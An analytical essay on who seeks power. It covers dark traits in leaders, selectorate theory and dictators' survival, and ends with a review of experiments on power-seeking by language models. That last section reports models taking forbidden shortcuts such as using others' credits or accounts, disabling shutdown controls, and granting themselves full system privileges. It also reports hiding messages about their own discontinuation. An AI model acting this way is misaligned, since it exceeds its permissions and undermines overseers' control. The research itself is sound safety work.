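Narcissists have some of the qualities that people expect in a leader, such as confidence and social dominance. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined 18 samples totalling 3,131 people and found a corrected correlation of .16 between narcissism and leadership emergence. Two-thirds of the samples consisted of students, for whom the correlation was .17, compared with .12 for working adults.

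The advantage may shrink as people get to know the narcissist. When raters had known the person for less than a week, the correlation was .18. It was .09 when they had known the person longer, although this figure comes from only five samples and the difference could be due to chance. Grijalva and colleagues also describe a 1998 study by Delroy Paulhus in which students met for discussions over several weeks. Group members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but found them arrogant and cold by the end.

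Narcissists also tend to be extraverted, and extraverts often emerge as leaders. To find out what narcissism adds, Grijalva and colleagues estimated its effect with extraversion held constant, which amounts to comparing people who are equally extraverted. Narcissism correlated at .55 with extraversion, and they took the figure of .33 for extraversion and emergence from Judge and colleagues. The standard formula gives

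(.16 − .55 × .33) / (1 − .55²) = −.03.

From extraversion alone, we would expect a correlation of about .18 between narcissism and emerging as a leader. That is slightly more than the whole observed correlation, so subtracting it in the numerator leaves no positive association. Of two equally extraverted people, the more narcissistic one is no more likely to emerge as a leader.

Disposition may still matter despite this result. Measures of extraversion include assertiveness, which is also part of narcissism, so holding extraversion constant removes part of narcissism too. The result suggests that assertive, outgoing behaviour helps narcissists emerge as leaders, and that vanity and entitlement add nothing.

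Narcissism had almost no correlation with leadership effectiveness (.03), except when leaders rated themselves. Their own ratings correlated with their narcissism at .29, compared with .04 for their supervisors' ratings. In a separate analysis of six samples of working adults, Grijalva and colleagues found that leaders with moderate narcissism did best, but the pattern was weak and statistically significant in only two of the samples.

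### Boddy's case that a few psychopaths do great harm

The management researcher Clive Boddy argues that even a small number of corporate psychopaths can do a lot of damage. *Leaders without ethics in global business* (Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin, 2010) describes them as ruthless employees who get into organisations and win promotion to senior posts. The three researchers surveyed 346 white-collar workers and found higher levels of psychopathy in senior positions. Boddy's thesis, *Corporate psychopaths in Australian workplaces*, examined the effects of such people on their organisations, including bullying, conflict and employees' withdrawal from work.

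A small group can cause a large share of the harm only if each member causes far more than average. If 1% of managers each bullied ten times as much as any other manager, they would account for about 9% of all bullying. To account for half of it, they would each have to bully about a hundred times as much.

Surveys of this size can't easily show that. If 1.2% of people reach the Checklist's threshold, a survey of 346 workers, or of their 346 managers, would include only about four psychopaths. A survey that finds many more must be using a looser definition. In Boddy's research, employees also rate both a manager's personality and how the manager treats people, so the two ratings aren't independent. Someone bullied by a manager is likely to call that manager callous and remorseless, whether or not a clinician would agree.

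Boddy's work is also mainly about harm. Smith (2013), in *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace*, notes that most researchers have concentrated on the harm psychopathy does, but that scattered research, including Babiak's study, links it with some useful leadership behaviour.

Other studies suggest that Boddy is right about the direction of the effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples and found that people with more psychopathic traits did their jobs less well. The "dark triad" is psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. According to *When it's not safe to be me*, employees whose supervisors are more psychopathic report more distress and exhaustion.

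*No Regard for Those Who Need It* avoids the problem of one person giving both ratings. Supervisors rated their own psychopathic traits, and their subordinates rated how often the supervisors served their own interests. The correlation was .24. The average rating for self-serving behaviour was 1.41, and we would expect a supervisor two standard deviations above average in psychopathy to get about 1.65. The difference is real but small, although this study may have included few supervisors as extreme as the people Boddy has in mind.

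### Seeking power or being selected for it

People with dark traits are slightly more common among leaders. They may try harder to get power, or organisations may prefer to give it to them. Only the first explanation would be evidence of power-seeking.

*In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021) describes the theory behind the second explanation, that some features of psychopathy look like qualities companies want in a leader. For example, Babiak and colleagues write that a board may mistake grandiosity for self-confidence, unrealistic goals for strategic vision and a lack of feeling for toughness. A psychopathic manager could then rise without wanting power any more than her colleagues do.

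In support of the first explanation, Brooks and colleagues describe the desire to control and dominate others as a central psychopathic trait, but they are discussing criminals. *The Dark Triad traits in the South African workplace* says that psychopathic people gravitate towards high-risk, high-reward jobs. These descriptions are plausible, but to test them we would need to count who applies for powerful jobs.

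Suppose 4% of a company's staff score high on meanness, but 8% of the people it promotes do. If 8% of applicants for promotion also scored high, mean people applied more often and the company promoted them at the same rate as other applicants. If only 4% of applicants scored high, mean people applied no more often than others and the company favoured them. Most studies look only at people who already have power, so they can't distinguish these cases.

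Companies often keep their lists of high-potential staff secret, so employees can't apply to be on them. In Babiak's sample, psychopathic people were about as likely as others to be on these lists, which is some evidence against the idea that companies prefer them. But they made the lists at that rate despite poor appraisals, so companies may have been giving them too much credit for charm.

In experiments with leaderless groups, a vote at the end can't show whether a narcissist came to lead by seeking the role or by being selected for it. Although everyone takes part and nobody applies, a narcissist can still seek the lead by talking first and interrupting people, and the group can then accept or ignore the attempt, all within the same hour.

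Power may also make people meaner. Most of the research couldn't detect that because, according to *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, studies of dark traits at work mostly rely on surveys that ask people about themselves only once.

A better study would measure everyone's traits when they joined a company and record for the next ten years who applied for each post and who got it. The Swedish data on winning and losing candidates have this structure but don't include measures of psychopathy or narcissism.

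A company could also run an experiment in which it automatically considers every eligible employee for promotion in a randomly chosen half of its departments, and still requires people to apply in the other half. If mean people were overrepresented among those promoted in the departments that required applications but not in the others, the explanation would be that they seek promotion more. If they were overrepresented in both, the company's judgement would be at fault. The company could also test how much charm matters by having some panels decide from performance records, without an interview.

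No company could ethically make some of its managers more callous to test whether they then sought more power, but researchers have trained harmful traits into AI models.

### How large the effects are

Psychopathy and narcissism give people only a small advantage in gaining power. The correlation of .16 for narcissism implies that, of two people picked at random, the more narcissistic would emerge as the stronger leader about 55% of the time. The community survey's correlation of .13 implies that the person with more psychopathic traits would have held more leadership positions about 54% of the time. For extraversion, the percentage is about 61%.

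A small correlation can still make psychopaths noticeably more common at the very top. If 1.2% of the public are psychopaths, psychopathy and power correlate at .13, and both follow a normal distribution, then about 3.3% of the most powerful one in a thousand people would be psychopaths. That is nearly three times the share in the public and close to the 3.9% in Babiak's sample. For the share to reach one in five, the correlation would have to be about .45, well above extraversion's correlation of .33 with leadership emergence. The calculation is rough because Checklist scores don't follow a normal distribution and the .13 correlation comes from a questionnaire.

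Psychopathy seems to make more difference to how people use power than to whether they hold it. Its correlation of .24 with self-serving behaviour is nearly twice as large as its correlation with holding leadership positions, and the correlations with poor management in Babiak's sample were larger still. The difference is uncertain because Landay, Harms and Credé found only a slight overall effect on leaders' effectiveness. That average may hide the different effects of boldness, which can help a leader, and meanness, which probably doesn't.

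The harm may also depend on how much control a leader has. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) describes research in which leaders reported their own psychopathic traits and whether they decided matters such as their employees' pay rises and promotions. Subordinates rated the team's performance. Meanness was linked to worse performance when leaders had a lot of this control. This suggests that a company could limit the damage by giving any one manager less say over other people's careers.

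## Selectorate theory and the support a ruler needs

Selectorate theory explains how rulers keep power by looking at the institutions they rule under, with hardly any reference to their personalities. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They start from the premise that nobody rules alone. Even a dictator needs people to command the army and collect taxes, and those people may decide they would do better under someone else.

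### The price of loyalty

The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a democracy, S is roughly the electorate, but W can be much less than half of it. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an online overview of the theory, gives the example of first-past-the-post voting. A prime minister needs the support of about half the legislators, and each of them needs about half the votes in a district, so about a quarter of the voters can be enough. In a dictatorship, W may be a few hundred officers and officials.

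A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and well-paid posts, which go only to people she chooses. She can also provide public goods, such as national defence and fair courts, which benefit everyone whether they support her or not.

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) describe the contest as a game with many rounds. In each round the leader has a fixed revenue. She picks a coalition, offers its members a mix of public and private goods, and keeps whatever is left. A challenger then picks his own coalition and makes a rival offer. The leader loses power only if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him.

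A challenger can't make a believable promise about later rounds. Everyone in the selectorate has some affinity for each leader, based on friendship, ideology or anything else, but nobody knows how strong it is for a new ruler until he takes office. He will then rebuild his coalition from the people closest to him and drop many of those who helped him take power. Anyone considering switching sides therefore has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in his coalition. The current ruler has already rebuilt her coalition this way, so her supporters can count on their rewards.

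Suppose a ruler with a selectorate (S) of one million people has $1 billion a year to share and spends all of it on private goods.

| | W = 1,000 | W = 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment to each member | $1,000,000 | $2,500 |
| Chance of a lasting place under a challenger | 0.1% | 40% |
| Expected yearly payment after defecting | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected yearly loss from defecting | $999,000 | $1,500 |

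A defector can expect an average of $1,000 a year in both cases, because the new ruler divides the same $1 billion among supporters drawn from the same million people. Defecting therefore means an expected loss of almost $1 million a year for a member of the small coalition, compared with $1,500 for a member of the large one.

The ruler with the small coalition doesn't need to pay her supporters anything like a million dollars each. Let R be her revenue, m the amount she spends on the coalition each year, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that supporters give to next year's money compared with this year's. A loyal member receives m/W every year. A defector receives R/W in the first year, since the challenger will promise everything he has, and after that has a W/S chance of receiving m/W. If we leave out public goods and affinity, the least she can spend without losing her coalition is

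m = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S).

With δ at .9, the ruler with 1,000 supporters needs to spend about $100 million a year and can keep the other $900 million. Each supporter gets about $100,000, a tenth of what the challenger promises, and stays loyal anyway. The ruler with 400,000 supporters needs to spend about $156 million.

Public goods make the gap much wider. Suppose spending the whole billion on roads and schools would be worth $3,000 to each resident. The 1,000 insiders would still rather have cash, but members of the larger coalition would prefer the roads and schools to $2,500. A defector can use the roads whoever is in charge, so he risks nothing by switching. The ruler therefore has to match the challenger's full offer and keep nothing for herself. This is an extreme case. In the full model, every leader provides a mix of public and private goods, and those with larger coalitions spend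 more in total and a larger share of it on public goods.

Loyalty also costs less when the selectorate is larger. If only 2,000 people had a say and the ruler still needed 1,000 of them, as in a monarchy with a small court, a defector would have a 50% chance of a lasting place, and loyalty would cost about $182 million instead of $100 million. A ruler is safest when millions of people could replace any of her supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders would most like "autocratic regimes with universal suffrage", meaning rigged elections.

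Patient supporters also cost a ruler less, because they have more to lose by switching and so accept less now. If supporters cared half as much about next year's money as about this year's (δ = .5), the ruler with 1,000 supporters would have to spend $500 million to keep them.

### A ruler with almost no traits

The model contains very little about the ruler. She and the challenger have the same revenue and are equally good at turning it into public goods, so neither is more competent. Personal qualities could enter only through affinity, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concentrate on the case where affinity is close to zero, so personal appeal can't make up for offering supporters less. Everyone also calculates perfectly. The model therefore can't show what greater capability would add, and neither can Turner and colleagues' theorem about optimal agents.

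Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume in their model that all leaders want to hold office, because office is "a minimal requirement to achieve any other political end". This is instrumental convergence applied to politicians, though they don't test it. The assumption is probably safe for most people who have competed for office and won, since those who didn't want it would mostly have dropped out earlier. It is much less safe for the million people in the selectorate.

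Later work on the theory gives more weight to one personal characteristic, the ruler's health. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that supporters are loyal only while they expect the ruler to be around to pay them. Their example is Robert Mugabe, who kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite for 37 years while the economy collapsed. His supporters turned on him when his health was failing and they feared his wife would succeed him. Patel, who claims that power rests on legitimacy, also holds that rulers depend on other people's cooperation, but in selectorate theory supporters cooperate because the ruler pays them.

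### Testing the theory across countries

Nobody can count a dictator's essential supporters from public records. The original tests therefore used estimates of W based on existing ratings of political systems, such as how openly and competitively a country chose its chief executive. W could take five values and S three. In these tests, countries with larger coalitions had higher incomes, faster growth, more civil liberties, better public health and less corruption. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was estimated to add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy.

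Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that much of this came from a statistical mistake. Coalition size and democracy are strongly correlated in the data (about .8). A standard regression estimates the effect of each only from the variation it doesn't share with the other. The original tests instead replaced the democracy score with the part of it that coalition size couldn't predict, so all the shared variation counted as an effect of coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that this gives the same estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out altogether.

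The correction sometimes reversed a result. In the original regression, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with government spending that was higher by 2.3 percentage points of national income. With democracy and income properly included, it was associated with spending that was 4.5 points lower. Of the 70 estimates that Clarke and Stone re-examined, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The original estimate for life expectancy was more than four times too large, so the gain would be about three years at most.

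The four authors replied in the same journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method but not the critics' conclusion. In new regressions that controlled for the parts of democracy not included in W, coalition size had the predicted, statistically significant relationship with 28 of 31 public and private goods.

Part of this dispute is about what W measures. If open, competitive elections make a ruler depend on many people, then controlling for a democracy score that includes those elections removes some of the effect the theory predicts. But if W consists mostly of ratings of elections, a strong result for W may only show that democracies govern better, which many other theories also predict. Clarke and Stone also note that W and W/S correlated at .99 in the original data. The tests therefore couldn't distinguish the theory's explanation, that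 a small W/S makes supporters loyal, from other reasons a small W might matter.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since built a finer measure from V-Dem, a large project in which country experts rate political institutions. It combines four ratings: the independence of the body that runs elections, the independence of opposition parties, how easily people can form a party, and whether power passes by inheritance or within the army or a single party. They put the ratings on a common scale, average them, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), they compared this measure with eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally did better, even when they looked at dictatorships and democracies separately.

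That result supports the theory better than the original tests did, since a measure that only separated democracies from dictatorships couldn't explain differences among dictatorships. But the new measure still rates institutions rather than counting supporters. It also covers only W, so the effect of S remains largely untested.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have used selectorate theory to study how rulers respond to danger. They estimated each country's yearly risk of a revolution and of a coup from the leader's health and time in office, the state of the economy, and the size of the coalition. For each year, they compared the coalition's size one year earlier with its size two years later. Coalitions tended to grow when the risk of revolution was higher and shrink when the risk of a coup was higher, as the theory predicts. The estimated risks predicted institutional change at least as well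 as actual revolutions and coups did. However, nobody recorded what the leaders feared, so we can only infer that they were responding to these risks.

In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson doubt that the theory's concepts fit dictatorships, arguing that it is hard to define a selectorate or a winning coalition where there are no formal rules for replacing the ruler, or where the rules don't matter. For example, the ruler of a one-party state with five million party members, a central committee of 300 and a politburo of 20 might need the support of 11 politburo members to stay in office. Those 11 are 55% of the selectorate if it is the politburo, about 4% if it is the central committee, and about 0.0002% if it is the whole party. The theory predicts weak loyalty to the ruler if the selectorate is the politburo and extreme loyalty if it is the whole party.

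### How dictators lose power

The theory implies that rulers with small coalitions should last longer, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders on average. Autocrats are most at risk of losing power in their first few years. The researchers' explanation is that a new ruler needs time to learn whom to trust, and until then no supporter's place is secure. These findings fit the theory but could also have other causes, since democratic leaders face regular elections and often term limits, and a dictator can have a rival arrested.

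When dictators fall, the people responsible are usually insiders who already had some share of power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who had lost power unconstitutionally since the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

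Later counts of coups differ considerably. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, reports that coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015 in one dataset, while another lists 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. The total depends on what researchers count as a coup, but coups are the most common kind of irregular exit even in the smaller count.

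Svolik's count can be consistent with the claim that small coalitions are loyal, because it covers how dictators fell, not how often they fell. If insiders rarely defect but the public has almost no means of removing a ruler, insiders will still cause most of the removals. The count does show that dictators have most reason to watch insiders.

A small group may not be the safest one for a ruler to depend on. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues that a dictator who shares power with many people is better protected, because large groups have trouble agreeing on a plot. The selectorate model leaves this problem out, since a challenger in it needs to win over only one member of the ruler's coalition and can fill the remaining places from outside. A real plotter may need the support of a dozen generals, any of whom could report him.

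More direct data on supporters come from Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025), who drew on about 1,000 country experts to estimate the size and make-up of the groups supporting some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) report in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* that, in these data, regimes survived longer when their coalitions were larger and when they drew support from more kinds of people. An otherwise average regime supported by a single social group had about a 10% chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4% for one supported by ten or more groups.

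Larger coalitions reduced the risk of a popular uprising, which fits the idea that rulers who fear the public should widen their support. They didn't reduce the risk of a military coup. Kiflemariam and Knutsen list coups among the dangers of a narrow coalition, but their estimates for coalition size don't support this. The results also concern the survival of regimes, not individual rulers, and an arrangement that helps one person keep power may be bad for the survival of the system. A dictator can rule for 30 years over a system that collapses when he dies, while a democracy can last for a century and replace its leader every few years.

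### What rulers' backgrounds add

Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) collected evidence that it matters who is in charge, which selectorate theory alone would not predict. For *Why Leaders Fight* they recorded more than 20 characteristics of every world leader from 1875 to 2004, including military service, childhood and marriage, and compared them with the leaders' decisions to start wars and smaller military conflicts. They found that leaders' characteristics mattered about as much as domestic political institutions or the international system, and sometimes more.

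*How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* used data on more than 2,500 heads of state and found that former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start conflicts. Soldiers who never fought may be more willing to use force because they learned to see it as useful without experiencing the harm it does. *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a book review in War on the Rocks, adds two more risk factors, coming to power in a coup and being older.

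These are background facts, not measures of personality, and a leader's background is related to the country's circumstances. A state that has just had a civil war is more likely to have a former rebel as president, and it may also have more enemies. The data also cover what leaders did with power, so they can't show that a taste for risk helped anyone gain or keep it.

Selectorate theory can accommodate some of this. In the example above, the ruler with 1,000 supporters has to spend $100 million on them whatever her character, but she can spend the other $900 million as she likes, whether on palaces or hospitals. The ruler who has to match a challenger's full offer has no such choice. So the theory implies that a ruler's disposition should affect policy most where she depends on the fewest people.

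The same person can also behave very differently under different institutions. Bueno de Mesquita uses the example of Leopold II, who became king of the Belgians in 1865 and also personally ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament, and the country became richer and expanded its citizens' rights. In the Congo he needed little support beyond the officials and soldiers he paid, and his regime enforced rubber quotas with forced labour, mutilation and killing. Leopold's personality was presumably much the same in both places. But he may have cared less about Africans than about Belgians, which is also a disposition, so the contrast can't fully separate the effect of institutions from that of disposition.

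### Whether institutions select for certain dispositions

Institutions could make rulers' dispositions unimportant by forcing every ruler to behave the same way. They could also allow only people with certain dispositions to reach the top. The selectorate model describes the first effect, but the second probably happens as well.

A failed bid for power has much worse consequences in some systems than in others. If we ignore scruples and the appeal of a quiet life, Carlsmith's inequality implies that a person should try for power when the chance of success is greater than F/(A + F), where A is how good winning would be and F is how bad failing would be. Suppose two equally capable officers could each stage a coup with a 40% chance of success, and both value winning at 100. The first would find prison or execution as bad as winning is good, so F is 100 and he doesn't try, because he needs a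 chance above 50%. The second is less afraid, so F is 50 and he does try, because he needs only a chance above 33%.

If the country held fair elections, losing might cost the first officer 10 and the second 5. Both should then stand even if their chances were well below 40%. Coups would therefore select for people who tolerate danger, and elections would do so much less. This may be part of the reason why leaders who came to power by force started more conflicts. (Like Carlsmith's hacker, the first officer might also try if he were more capable.)

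Rulers do some of the selecting themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe a dilemma, also studied by other researchers, in which an autocrat needs competent supporters to help run the country, but competent supporters make dangerous rivals. An autocrat who feels insecure may prefer a loyal but mediocre head of the army. A capable officer could then improve his chances of promotion by seeming less capable or by showing no interest in the top job. An organisation like this would reward deference, real or convincingly faked, for as long as the ruler stayed in power.

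In Sweden, by contrast, parties seem to have promoted their more capable members. Selectorate theory suggests a reason for the difference. A party that needs millions of votes has to compete by offering good public policy, which takes skill to produce, while a dictator with 1,000 supporters mainly needs people who won't betray her. If so, the correlation between intelligence and power isn't fixed, and it should be lower where rulers depend on small coalitions. This is only a prediction for dictatorships, because none has published test scores for everyone who tried to join the ruler's inner circle.

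Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that a ruler facing a revolt can either provide more public goods or suppress the freedoms that help people organise, and that the choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. A ruler who taxes wages needs people to keep working, while one who sells oil can do without most of them. AI systems that replaced workers or soldiers might reduce a ruler's dependence on people further, and the ruler would then face fewer penalties for cruelty.

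### Who enters the contest

Selectorate theory doesn't explain who tries to gain power, or why. Its model has exactly one challenger in every round, who doesn't choose whether to run and gives up nothing by running. If he loses, another challenger replaces him. Supporters in the model can switch sides but can't seek power themselves, although in real coups they often do. The capability and disposition hypotheses differ only over what happens before this contest starts, when most people who could try for power decide not to.

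History doesn't easily fill this gap, because records of dictatorships are mainly about people who won. Powell and Thyne's list of coups, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use, does include failed attempts, but a plot has to get fairly far before anyone outside the palace hears of it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suspect that rulers prevent many coups, perhaps most, by purging the likely plotters or giving in to some of their demands. The data would not include an officer who considered a coup but decided it would fail, or one who could easily have succeeded but never wanted to rule.

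## Controlled tests of power-seeking in language models

Unlike historians of coups, researchers who test an AI model can record every attempt it makes to gain power, including failed ones, and every opportunity it passes up. Their results are therefore direct evidence about who seeks power, which most of the human data don't establish.

Early tests looked at what models said they wanted or how they played games. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write large sets of questions about traits such as the desire for power, and found that larger models were more likely to say they wanted to acquire resources and protect their goals. In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measure how much power an agent gains and how much harm it does, and reported some tension between winning points and behaving ethically. In more recent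 tests, researchers give a model files, software tools and a job to do, and check what it does with them.

### What makes models misbehave

*Propensity Inference*, an April 2026 paper by Olli Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on 628,653 samples collected from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one workplace, an AI assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, an employee asks the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the assistant can fail to send it.

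The researchers counted "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning acts that break norms or go against people's intentions. This is broader than power-seeking. Hiding the message about its own discontinuation would keep the assistant in its position, but in another workplace it could leak evidence of espionage to a supposed government investigator, which wouldn't obviously gain it anything.

They then varied 12 features of each workplace. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent that weighs consequences:

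- whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal
- whether that goal or the AI's values conflict with what people want
- whether someone plans to replace or restrict the AI
- whether people will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant text and the date. The researchers set the features at random and independently of one another, so they could estimate the effect of each with

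odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂).

Here b depends on the model and the workplace, and each c is the contribution of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a 5% rate to about 10%, or a 33% rate to 50%.

To compare the two groups of features, let A be how much the strategic features alone improve the fit, B how much the non-strategic ones alone improve it, and C how much all 12 improve it together. The strategic share is

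(A − B + C) / 2C.

If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the share is 55%, the average of what the strategic features explain on their own (60) and what they add when the other features are already in the model (50).

Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation, and for between 30% and 70% in most of the 17 models with enough data. The researchers weren't sure whether half is a lot, and the label "strategic" makes the figure harder to interpret. Three of the four features with the largest effects were instructions to pursue a goal, to avoid misaligned behaviour, and either to act independently or to consult people. The researchers class the first as strategic, but a model that pursues a goal because its system prompt instructs it to may simply be following instructions too readily.

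The study also sorted the models into four capability groups, from one that included GPT-4o up to one that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. If better planners were quicker to notice when misbehaviour would benefit them, the strategic share should rise with capability, but it showed no clear trend. The study compares the causes of misbehaviour, not its overall rate, so it doesn't test whether stronger models misbehave more often.

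One feature, a conflict between the model's goals and people's, did affect the more capable models more, and the effect was especially large in the Claude 4.5 models. This roughly fits the long-range-goals hypothesis, on which capability matters when an agent has a goal to protect. But the researchers found a more benign explanation when they read the transcripts from the chip-purchase workplace: the Claude models often hadn't sent the email because they had stopped to ask the employee for clarification. A sensible human assistant might do the same if the request seemed to conflict with other instructions, although the employee could still have lost the decision because of the delay.

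Whether the misbehaviour would work had only a small effect on whether the models misbehaved. An agent that sought power as a means to something else should be less likely to try when the attempt is pointless, so this counts against the idea that the models were acting strategically. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the workplace descriptions often spent several paragraphs on threats and conflicts, while the clues about whether an action would work tended to be subtler, and nobody checked whether the models had understood them.

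### Taking forbidden shortcuts

Evidence that usefulness matters is stronger when an agent can see the benefit for itself. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office tasks on a computer, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to keep a cloud service running when its team was short of credits. It could scale the service down and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

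The shortcuts also included using someone else's account to get more computing power and disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. These are close to the definition of power-seeking used here, since the model gains resources or protects itself in ways its role doesn't allow. Each of the 70 combinations of model and task ran three times in each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. Models took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). The table shows six of the conditions, and some of its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

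| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but success is described as critical | 4 |
| The rules are vague | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official procedure can't succeed | 37 |

When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. When the procedure couldn't succeed, the rate rose to almost 18%. Most of the models that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first.

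This pattern fits Carlsmith's inequality, in which an agent goes rogue only if the rogue plan looks better than the best acceptable one. Blocking the official procedure makes the best acceptable plan much worse. Making success critical changes little while the procedure works, because both plans lead to success. A condition that both made success critical and blocked the procedure would be more informative, but none of the eight conditions did this.

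Models used a permitted shortcut in 17 runs when it was useful and in 1 when it was not, which suggests that they took it because it helped. This result may differ from that of *Propensity Inference* because of what the models could observe. A model that checks its credit balance can tell whether a transfer would solve the problem, whereas a clue in an office email is easy to miss. Using a permitted shortcut isn't power-seeking, so this comparison shows that usefulness influences what models do, but not that it makes them break rules.

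The models differed greatly in how often they took shortcuts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17% of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, though with 168 runs each, their true rates could still be as high as about 2%. Differences in skill can't easily explain the gap, because the ten models together finished 98.9% of the tasks when the official procedure worked. When the official procedure for the cloud service failed, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the task unfinished.

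Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also tried simple remedies on the two Gemini models. In the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. These samples are small, but a tendency that a reminder can suppress is unlikely to be a direct result of capability.

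### Models as system administrators

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested for power-seeking more broadly, without offering one particular shortcut. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them ordinary maintenance jobs, such as creating a user account that can only read log files. An action counted as power-seeking if the model gave itself full control of the computer along the way. Each model did ten runs of ten consecutive tasks under each of four conditions, which makes 400 tasks per model and 2,800 in total.

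Azarm and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models they were testing, as the judge. It read all the transcripts and flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks. They also agreed with it on every unflagged task they sampled, but they didn't check all 2,749, so the true number could be higher. When the researchers told a model outright to gain privileges and expand its role, the judge flagged every run, so it can at least recognise obvious cases.

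After correction, the models' power-seeking rates ranged from 0% to 5.56%. For five of the models, we can compare these rates with how many tasks they completed.

| Model | Tasks completed, depending on the condition | Corrected power-seeking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 1.03% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 1.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31–43% | 0.00% |
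| GPT-5 mini | 20–38% | 0.28% |

The two models that completed the most tasks also had the highest rates of power-seeking, as the capability hypothesis predicts. But the rates correspond to only about four, six, three, zero and one tasks out of 400. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would still match at least this closely about one time in 15. Even if the relationship is real, the most capable models in the table passed up almost every opportunity to seek power.

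Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest rate, 5.56%, and accounted for more than half of the 40 confirmed cases. Some of its score reflects mistakes by the model. It could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one task it would start the next without being asked, guessing from its name what to do. The AI judge treated this as overreach, but Azarm and colleagues concluded that some of it was hallucination. Similarly, an employee who misreads a rota and starts a colleague's shift has exceeded her role without trying to gain anything. Other flagged behaviour was harder to excuse, such as models giving accounts more privileges than the task required.

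Grok 4 Fast scored zero and was also the least persistent model, giving up on difficult tasks after four or five turns. Azarm and colleagues use this to explain why it didn't cheat on the tests that checked its work. The explanation probably extends to power-seeking, because a model that gives up early seldom reaches the point where extra privileges would help. Across all the models, the AI judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer.

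A model can therefore score zero because it lacks persistence or because it respects limits. Persistence is a disposition that developers want, because an agent that gives up after five turns isn't much use. If developers train models to keep trying without also training them to respect limits, they may get more power-seeking as a side effect.

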